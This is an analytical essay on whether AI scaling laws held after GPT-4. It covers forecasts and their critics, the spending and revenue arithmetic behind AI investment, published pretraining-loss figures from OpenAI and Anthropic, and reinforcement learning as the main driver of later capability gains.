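| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Better use of the model | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner projected that compute would keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, as it had for a decade and a half. He used the same rate for improvements in algorithms. His best evidence for the rate for algorithms came from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI estimated, with less certainty, a similar rate for language models.

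The last row has no number because Aschenbrenner couldn't quantify these gains, which he called "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious handicaps. For example, a model does better on a mathematics problem when it can write out its working than when it has to answer immediately. On a set of tasks from METR, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the released version scored 20%, and later training and tools raised the score to nearly 40%. He thought the largest gain still to come would be from giving models more time to think. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, and he wanted models that could use millions, equivalent to months.

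GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler, and GPT-4 had those of a smart high-school student. By this reasoning, another jump of the same size would lead to models that could outperform people with doctorates.

Aschenbrenner's headline figure is a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, but half an order of magnitude a year from each of two sources gives only four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, in four years. The gap nearly closes if the count runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2027, almost five years. It also closes if someone builds a $100 billion computing cluster, which he considered plausible but less likely than one costing tens of billions. At the bottom of his range, effective compute grows 1,000-fold, far less than it grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

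Even a full 100,000-fold increase in compute may not bring an equal jump in ability, because each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before. Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on ability keeping pace with the logarithm of effective compute, and his evidence that it would was the record up to GPT-4.

Critics concentrated on the axis of Aschenbrenner's chart that runs from preschooler to AI researcher. One critic, in an article reposted by Portside, asked why the automated researcher should sit six orders of magnitude above GPT-4 instead of five, seven or ten. The article quoted the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied to Aschenbrenner that AGI by 2027 was plausible only because people were too ignorant to rule it out. In *AGI by 2027?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that GPT-4 matched a smart high-school student. He wrote that it did some things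 better and some worse, and very few reliably.

These objections cast more doubt on the date Aschenbrenner predicted than on the direction of progress. He said that the error bars were large. Developers had already used most of the good text on the internet, and he wrote that without a new idea "we'd plateau". He guessed that they would find one, partly because people in the industry were optimistic. He quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who did not expect a shortage of data to stop progress.

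### nost on the missing step

Three years before Aschenbrenner's essay, a blogger known as nostalgebraist had identified the assumption it depends on. He had run a chatbot on successively larger GPT models and read tens of thousands of their outputs. In an unfinished draft, *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), he accepted nearly all of the enthusiasts' case. He agreed that more compute and data would keep lowering the loss, perhaps to its floor, and that a model that predicted text perfectly would have a large share of all human abilities.

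He doubted that any of this would happen fast enough to matter. The near-term forecasts follow if ten times the compute makes a model noticeably smarter. But if the interesting abilities appear only with the last small reduction in loss, and reaching them takes a hundred orders of magnitude more compute, the theory can be entirely correct and still have no practical consequence. The enthusiasts' only evidence about speed was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, and he did not think anyone had measured this properly.

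The GPT-3 paper had tested the model by putting worked examples in a prompt. A language model is trained to continue text plausibly, not to give right answers, so a poor score may only mean that the model failed to infer the task from the prompt. Larger models are better both at inferring the task and at doing it, and a score from prompting can't separate the two. nost preferred tests that first train the model on the task, which rewards it for right answers. On most tasks, GPT-3 with prompts did about as well as BERT-Large, an older Google model with a five-hundredth of the parameters, did after such training. Either the prompts failed to show most of what GPT-3 could do, or a 500-fold increase in size had improved performance very little.

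He himself thought that scale removes noise. Training penalises a model most for its worst predictions, so a growing model first improves where it is weakest and becomes passable at almost everything while it is still small. Further growth makes its lapses rarer. His example was a Harry Potter plot summary by GPT-3 in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing, before the text turns into a cheerful film review. He predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes less often and that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal".

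The smooth loss curves plausibly show that scale mostly removes noise, but that doesn't make the effect "banal". One wrong token can spoil an answer and one error can ruin a long job, so making errors less often can be enough to turn a useless model into a useful one.

Within months nost had added corrections to the draft. He had missed a March 2021 paper that described a way of training GPT models on a task that made them competitive with BERT models of similar size. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, also showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, which he had thought almost never happened. He no longer fully endorsed all of his claims, but his point about speed did not depend on the parts he withdrew.

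### Marcus on babies that double in weight

Marcus had argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning, the family of methods behind GPT, was hitting a wall. He wrote that predicting words is different from understanding them, so a scaling law for prediction is not a scaling law for understanding. He also argued that scaling laws are not laws of nature, and in Fortune (2025) he compared them to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He recalled that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had publicly ridiculed the essay.

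More careful replies pointed to Marcus's record. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) that Marcus had published lists of questions that GPT models got wrong, and that later models got most of them right. Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw no sign that the underlying problem had gone away. He held the same position in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), where he wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped". The two sides disagreed about whether more right answers are evidence of understanding, and a better model can't settle that because each side can explain the improvement.

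In October 2023, Marcus observed in *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?* that businesses, legislators and military planners were all making plans around a model that didn't exist yet. In May, Altman had told the US Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start within six months. Marcus suspected that early tests had gone badly, but he had no direct evidence and acknowledged that cost was another possible explanation. He warned that very high valuations could drop quickly if GPT-5 fell short.

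In May 2026, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* criticized extrapolation from early growth. A baby may double in weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling every few months until it leaves for college. A 7.5-pound newborn that doubled every four months would pass a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. Marcus applied this "trillion pound baby fallacy" to METR's chart of time horizons and to a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030.

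The comparison with a baby's growth is a good reason to expect the doubling to end at some point, but it doesn't help predict when. People know when babies stop growing because they have seen adults. Marcus named limits that AI might reach, such as energy and chips, but investors would need numbers for those limits to judge whether the curve has one more doubling left or ten.

### What the executives claimed

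Company executives made the same forecast as the essayists, with more at stake. In July 2024 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said on a podcast by the venture-capital firm Sequoia that scaling had not reached diminishing returns. He added that outsiders could check the exponential only every couple of years, because supercomputers and the models trained on them take that long to build. He was right about the delay, which also means that nobody can test a claim made between two generations of models until companies have spent the money to build the next one.

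Confidence rose over the following winter. *The case for AGI by 2030* reports that Altman said in November 2024 that the rate of progress continued, and in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. That same month, Amodei said he had never been more confident that powerful AI was two or three years away. Both men were raising money at the time, which gave them reason to sound confident whether or not they were right.

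Altman made the economic argument in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each further step in intelligence would then cost ten times as much as the one before, so he accepted that returns diminish in this sense. He still argued for spending more, because he claimed that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If so, exponential spending can pay for itself. The scaling laws offer some support for the logarithmic relationship but none for the claim about economic value, which investors' returns depend on.

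### The money

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and announced a further investment in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake of about 27% at $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had committed. Anthropic's investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026.

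Most of the money goes into data centres and chips, and four companies spend the largest share of it. CNBC put the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $230 billion in 2024. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the total at $410 billion for 2025 and the companies' plans for 2026 at $725 billion. Amazon later raised its 2026 plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These totals include spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

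| Year | Capital spending, four companies | OpenAI's annualised revenue | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $230 billion | $6 billion | $157 billion (October) |
| 2025 | $410 billion | over $20 billion | $500 billion (October) |
| 2026 | $725 billion (planned) | near $70 billion (September, unconfirmed) | $852 billion (March); about $1.4 trillion sought (September) |

The revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 come from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Axios reported the 2026 figure from unnamed sources, and Bloomberg reported the valuation OpenAI was seeking that September. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it exceeds revenue over the past year.

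Capital spending grew by a factor of 1.78 in 2025 and, under the plans in the table, by 1.77 in 2026. These similar factors are consistent with exponential growth, but they cover only two years, and the 2024 figure comes from a different count. OpenAI's valuation grew about ninefold between October 2024 and the funding it sought in September 2026, while its annualised revenue grew almost twelvefold. The valuation therefore fell from about 26 times annualised revenue to about 20 times. If enthusiasm for scaling alone had driven the valuation up, it should have risen faster than revenue.

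### Why they invested

The earliest of several documented motives for investing predates the scaling laws, which Kaplan and colleagues published half a year after Microsoft's first investment. In June 2019, weeks before that investment, Scott emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT because its computers were inadequate, and he thought the company was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. The email became public years later through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

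In a 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic said it wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

The large technology companies gave a similar mixture of reasons on their results calls. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times the compute of Llama 3, so Meta was using scaling directly as a planning rule. He added that he would rather build capacity too early than too late. A week earlier, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had said that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Andy Jassy of Amazon instead cited customer demand, telling investors in February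 2025 that the company bought capacity only when it saw significant signs of it.

Masayoshi Son of SoftBank came closest to investing directly in the expectation that exponential gains would continue. In October 2024 he predicted that AI would be 10,000 times as smart as a human by 2035, and thought that getting there might take more than $9 trillion of spending on data centres and chips. Five months later SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI.

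Marcus estimated in Fortune that about half a trillion dollars had gone into AI on the premise that scaling would work. The sum is plausible, but that premise explains only part of the spending. A company that fears being left behind will spend even if it thinks the curve has only an even chance of continuing, because it expects its rivals to spend. It may also keep spending for a while after progress slows, because its rivals haven't stopped. Jassy's reason was customer demand, and spending that follows demand should fall when orders do.

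### How much revenue would repay the spending?

In *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, estimated how much revenue AI would have to generate to justify the spending on chips and data centres. He projected that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would reach annual sales of $150 billion by the end of that year. Chips are about half the cost of a data centre, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion to include energy, buildings and other costs. He then doubled it again, to $600 billion, assuming that the companies renting this capacity need a gross margin of 50%. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time was $3.4 billion. Even with generous guesses for the large technology companies' AI sales, Cahn found a shortfall of about $500 billion.

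The chips bought in one year must earn the $600 billion over their lifetime. If companies buy the same amount every year, the industry must also earn roughly $600 billion a year.

Nvidia reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July 2026, an annual rate of $356 billion. Cahn's two doublings bring the annual revenue required to $1.4 trillion. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios's figure for OpenAI is about $70 billion. Together, the two companies earn roughly a tenth of the required amount.

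The shortfall has more than doubled in dollars, but the required revenue has fallen relative to OpenAI's revenue, from about 176 times in June 2024 to about 20 times now. Revenue that more than triples each year will catch up with spending that grows by 77% a year if both rates last. Cahn's method overstates the gap by an unknown amount because it leaves out what the chips earn inside existing businesses, for instance by improving the choice of advertisements on Facebook.

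The forecast that Marcus mocked, in which Anthropic earns $2 trillion in 2030, would require its revenue to grow about 2.4-fold a year from the level of July 2026. Marcus may well be right that this extrapolation is absurd. But if Cahn's arithmetic is even roughly right, current spending on chips already requires the whole industry to earn more than $1 trillion a year, so an investor who finds such revenue absurd should think the same of the spending.

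### Two ways of misjudging a trend

Research on how people extend trends predicts both overestimates and underestimates. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sources of data on investors' expectations of the American stock market between 1963 and 2011. Investors expected high returns when recent returns had been high and prices had risen, but the returns that followed tended to be lower than usual.

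People also misjudge exponential growth when they see the numbers directly. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people the start of an exponential series and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the last. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000, but someone who keeps adding the latest increase of 93 gets 613.

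The two findings concern different quantities, so the same person can make both mistakes. An investor who watched OpenAI's valuation rise ninefold and extrapolated from those returns would expect similar gains to continue. Some investors in the telecom boom of the late 1990s lost heavily after extrapolating in this way. After prices fall, investors make the opposite error and become too pessimistic about a technology that may be improving as fast as before. Greenwood and Shleifer studied public stock markets, though, and nobody has shown that the few firms that price OpenAI's private shares behave the same way.

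The tendency to guess too low would lead people to underestimate capability, revenue and cost. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to Situational Awareness, the best model of June 2022 beat even the top of their range. Amodei described a similar surprise in May 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported. Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year, but in the first quarter revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold. Capital spending that grows by 77% a year increases almost tenfold in four years, from $725 billion to about $7 trillion. Adding the latest increase of $315 billion each year gives only about $2 trillion, so an investor who intuitively assumes the same increase every year will greatly underestimate the cost of continuing the curve.

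Gwern and Aschenbrenner avoided underestimating exponential growth by plotting the trend on logarithmic scales, where it forms a straight line that is easy to extend. However, the line can also be extended past the point where growth stops. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants were wrong to guess low because the series they saw was exponential. If AI progress follows an S-curve instead, someone who habitually guesses low may be closer to the truth than someone who extends the straight line.

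## Did progress flatten after GPT-4?

In November 2024, twenty months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the press reported that the next round of very large models had disappointed the companies building them. Many readers took this as the first sign that the early pace of progress was slowing. Outsiders could not check this until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed for more than two years, apart from one expensive model, and then fell steeply in 2026.

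### From Orion to GPT-5

The Information first reported that OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees found it no more reliable than its predecessor at certain tasks, including coding. Days later, Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that all three companies were shifting effort from pretraining to fine-tuning and to methods that have a model work through a problem in several steps. The news reports relied on employees' accounts and gave no loss figures, so they could not show whether the models had fallen short of the scaling laws' forecasts.

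In June 2024 Anthropic promised a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a large one, Claude 3.5 Opus, for later that year. It released Haiku but removed the mention of Opus from its website. A spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision, according to a Bloomberg passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he still planned to release Opus but would not give a date, and the company never released it. He called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain.

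The missing Opus was part of a wider pattern. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* observed that over the previous year the leading companies had released smaller models that did surprisingly well, but no larger ones that were dramatically better than the best existing model.

That month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told a machine-learning conference in Vancouver that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end". He argued that chips and computing clusters keep getting better, but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel that the industry was using up. He expected developers to turn to synthetic data, agents and more computation when a model answers. Sutskever had helped persuade the field that scale works, so his listeners gave the remark more weight than the same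 claim from long-standing critics.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it was giant, expensive and unlikely to top the benchmarks. It was clearly better than GPT-4o, the company's standard model, by OpenAI's own figures. It correctly answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and solved 36.7% of the problems in a difficult high-school mathematics competition, against 9.3%. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, solved 87.3% of the same problems. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

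OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman had compared talking to it with consulting an expert with a doctorate. The launch went badly for reasons that had little to do with scaling. The software that chose which version of the model answered each question broke down on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o without notice, and restored it for paying users after they complained.

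Within a week of GPT-5's release, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, asked in The New Yorker, "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?" He argued that companies had turned to refining their existing models because building larger ones no longer brought large improvements, and that GPT-5 suggested refinement was a weaker substitute. The question was reasonable from what users could see that August. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 147 for o3, which had come out four months earlier.

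The spacing of the releases made progress look slower than it was. GPT-4 had led that index for about a year, so when a better model arrived, users compared it with an old one. The Decoder counted 17 changes of leader after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, each a smaller step than GPT-4 had been. People who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw a small gain, but anyone who had last used GPT-4 would have seen a very large one.

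### OpenAI publishes its losses

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward, in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company had treated such figures as trade secrets. He released them to support a proposal that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could monitor their models better.

His essay gives rounded values for three levels, about 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives more exact values for six models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz describes where several other models lie on the chart in his newsletter, thezvi. The table combines these in order of release. The perplexities are calculated assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

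| Model | Released | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 | close to GPT-4 | about 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 2.4 |
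| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | roughly 0.82 | about 2.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | – | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is indirect. Microsoft ran its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Perplexity fell by 7.7% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.8% from GPT-4 to o3, two years later. The second drop, about 0.008 in loss, is less than half the variation that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 between otherwise identical training runs, so it may not reflect a real improvement. GPT-4.5's perplexity was 3.3% lower than GPT-4's. GPT-6.2 Astra's was 13.8% lower than GPT-4's, and nearly all of that decline came after GPT-5.2.

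These percentages look small because they apply to a single token. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, GPT-4 40% and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%. Because these probabilities multiply over a longer passage, GPT-4 assigned a typical 100-token stretch of the test text about 3,000 times the probability that GPT-3.5 did. Compared with GPT-4, o3 assigned such a stretch only about twice the probability, GPT-4.5 about 30 times and GPT-6.2 Astra about three million times.

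Progress did flatten on this measure, and for longer than press reports in 2024 implied. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

### How far to trust the series

The test text is OpenAI's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Code is much easier to predict than prose because brackets must close and names recur, which explains why perplexities here lie between 2 and 3 while GPT-3 scored 20.5 on Penn Treebank. A model can also get better at code without getting better at everything else. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. If OpenAI put more or better code into its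 training data in 2026, part of the steep fall would come from that change.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has about twice the vocabulary, so it can often cover the same text with fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If it hasn't, the chart understates progress between 2023 and 2024. The change can't explain why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are level with one another, since all three use the new tokenizer.

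Suleyman suggests that companies instead report bits per byte, which divides a model's total error by the amount of text rather than the number of tokens. Differences between tokenizers would then not distort the comparison. Companies would still need a common test text, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's test text only because OpenAI gave it access.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of text. A small sample could exaggerate a change if, for example, newer models had seen similar code in training.

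Two pieces of evidence suggest that the drop is not an artefact peculiar to OpenAI. Microsoft's model reached a loss well below that of the flat years on the same text, which would be surprising if the drop came only from OpenAI's models growing familiar with OpenAI's code. Anthropic's losses, measured on its own test, follow a broadly similar course. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

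Anthropic's losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the changes can be compared. 机器之心 lists 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its two successors, released from June 2024 to February 2025, all scored 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November 2026. The loss fell by 0.029 in the 22 months before April 2026 and by 0.025 in the next seven, nearly three times as fast. The acceleration is milder than OpenAI's, and the flat stretch is shorter. Neither comparison rules out a shared cause, such as a general shift towards training on code.

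The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown too. If it were 0.70, GPT-4 would have been 0.21 above it, and OpenAI's unreleased model would have closed 85% of that gap. If it were 0.40, the same model would have closed only 35%. Pachocki expects measured progress to slow as models approach the floor, with smaller reductions in loss bringing larger gains in intelligence. He may be right, but then a slowing curve would be consistent with both faltering and rapid progress, which makes the measure hard to use as a test.

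Even a perfect measurement of loss would leave out much of what users care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. He still links fluent conversation to a loss of 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning to 0.91, and groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics to about 0.76, though he says nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematics but questions the cause, since much else about the models was improving at the same time.

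### Why the loss stood still

Most of the points on OpenAI's flat stretch are probably products built on the same base model rather than failed attempts to lower the loss. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and o3 differs by 0.002, which suggests that OpenAI pretrained a model once and then built several products on it. The three Claude Sonnets with a loss of 0.279 fit the same explanation. More reinforcement learning on an existing base model improves the product without changing the pretraining loss.

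That leaves GPT-4.5 as the one clear test of whether more scale still lowered OpenAI's loss. Its loss was 0.876, which is 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. The improvement predicted by the scaling laws depends on GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed, but outside observers commonly assume it was about ten times GPT-4's. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. The floor must lie below 0.732, the loss OpenAI's unreleased model reached, so GPT-4 was at least 0.18 above it. The expected improvement would therefore be at least 0.06, and GPT-4.5 achieved at most a little more than half of that.

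This looks like the shortfall the employees described, but the calculation is too uncertain to show that the law failed. Its constants come from web text, not code, and the tenfold figure is a guess. A change in tokenizer alone could account for most of the gap. If the new tokenizer used 3% fewer tokens for the same text, GPT-4.5's loss in GPT-4's units would be 0.85.

The later 0.14 fall in loss shows that the earlier model was not close to exhausting what pretraining could teach. It also weakens the simplest version of Sutskever's argument. There was still only one internet in 2026, but developers had kept finding ways to predict text better, perhaps by filtering it, reusing it or adding synthetic data. His more careful claim, that pretraining "as we know it" would end, is consistent with these improvements.

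Chips limited training more than text did during these years. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. Before 2024 the largest training cluster probably had about 30,000 H100s. In four months such a cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, six times GPT-4's estimated compute. To repeat the 67-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a company would have needed 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, which would have taken the same cluster almost four years.

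Nobody could therefore have trained a successor to GPT-4 with the usual generational increase in compute by the time users began asking for one. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly half a generation on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI numbered it accordingly. Some of the disappointment came from comparing this increase with earlier ones that were several times larger.

Most other models of the period used less compute than GPT-4.5. Anthropic told Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). That puts its training compute below five times the estimate for GPT-4. Erdil had already estimated that the leading models got smaller in 2024. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the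 first numbered GPT to use less than its predecessor.

Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more by spending on later stages of training. The scores Kaplan published support this explanation. He compared OpenAI's losses with their results on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both 机器之心 and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
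|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A much larger pretraining run added 10 points to GPT-4o's score, while reinforcement learning added 15.5 points in o1 and 22 in o3 with hardly any change in loss. Large models are also expensive to run because each token passes through more parameters, and GPT-4.5's high price reflected this. A company with limited chips therefore had good reason to train reasoning models on a medium-sized base and postpone the next very large run.

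Cheaper alternatives and scarce chips thus explain most of OpenAI's flat stretch without any failure of the scaling laws. They explain the recovery less well. If a shortage of chips had been all that held pretraining back, losses should have fallen when companies ran much bigger jobs. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. A cluster of 30,000 H100s could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under four months. At least for those models, what Anthropic had lacked in 2024 was knowledge of how to use the compute so well.

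Kaplan draws much the same conclusion. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, capability now grows mainly through better algorithms, so a model's loss is a much better indicator of its strength than the compute used in its final training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips can therefore hold back pretraining even when the final run is small, because researchers first need compute to find the better methods.

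OpenAI's account of its recovery is less specific. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. This matters because a fall in loss that comes from a new method neither confirms nor refutes the old scaling law.

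Pretraining gains returned, but capabilities did not speed up to match. In an analysis of 24 November, summarised by 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not accelerated nearly as much. Earlier, capabilities had improved while loss stood still.

The next plateau may be deliberate. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. If other developers adopt limits like those Pachocki proposed, losses could level off simply because they were keeping to an agreement.

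## What drove capability gains after GPT-4?

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, but o3 was a far stronger model. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and from letting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answered, and pretraining loss does not measure the effect of either. Other companies soon adopted the same methods.

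### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. This works well for mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, each with its own chain of reasoning, and the program marks the final answers right or wrong. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning in successful attempts more probable and the reasoning in failed ones less so. Over many rounds, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working, become more common.

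Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and each has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. At 0.01% per attempt, that falls to 0.6%, and nearly all the computing time goes to attempts that teach the model nothing. A better pretrained model occasionally solves harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. This fits Jakub Pachocki's account in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay from November 2026. He recalls that GPT-4 could already make productive use of written reasoning, which led the company to train for it specifically.

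Longer reasoning also gives the model more computation per answer. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so if GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimated, one token takes about 4 × 10¹¹ operations. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10,000 times as many operations with the same parameters. The model can also use the intermediate results it has written instead of reaching the answer in one step. Reinforcement learning makes the extra tokens more useful because it strengthens the ways of using them that lead to right answers.

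Pretraining loss doesn't reflect these gains because companies measure it before reinforcement learning begins. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, as the matching losses suggested. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains entirely to training done after pretraining.

### The same loss with different scores

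The table below extends Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house index. It adds Epoch AI's public scores and the Claude scores that IT之家 reports from the same post. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
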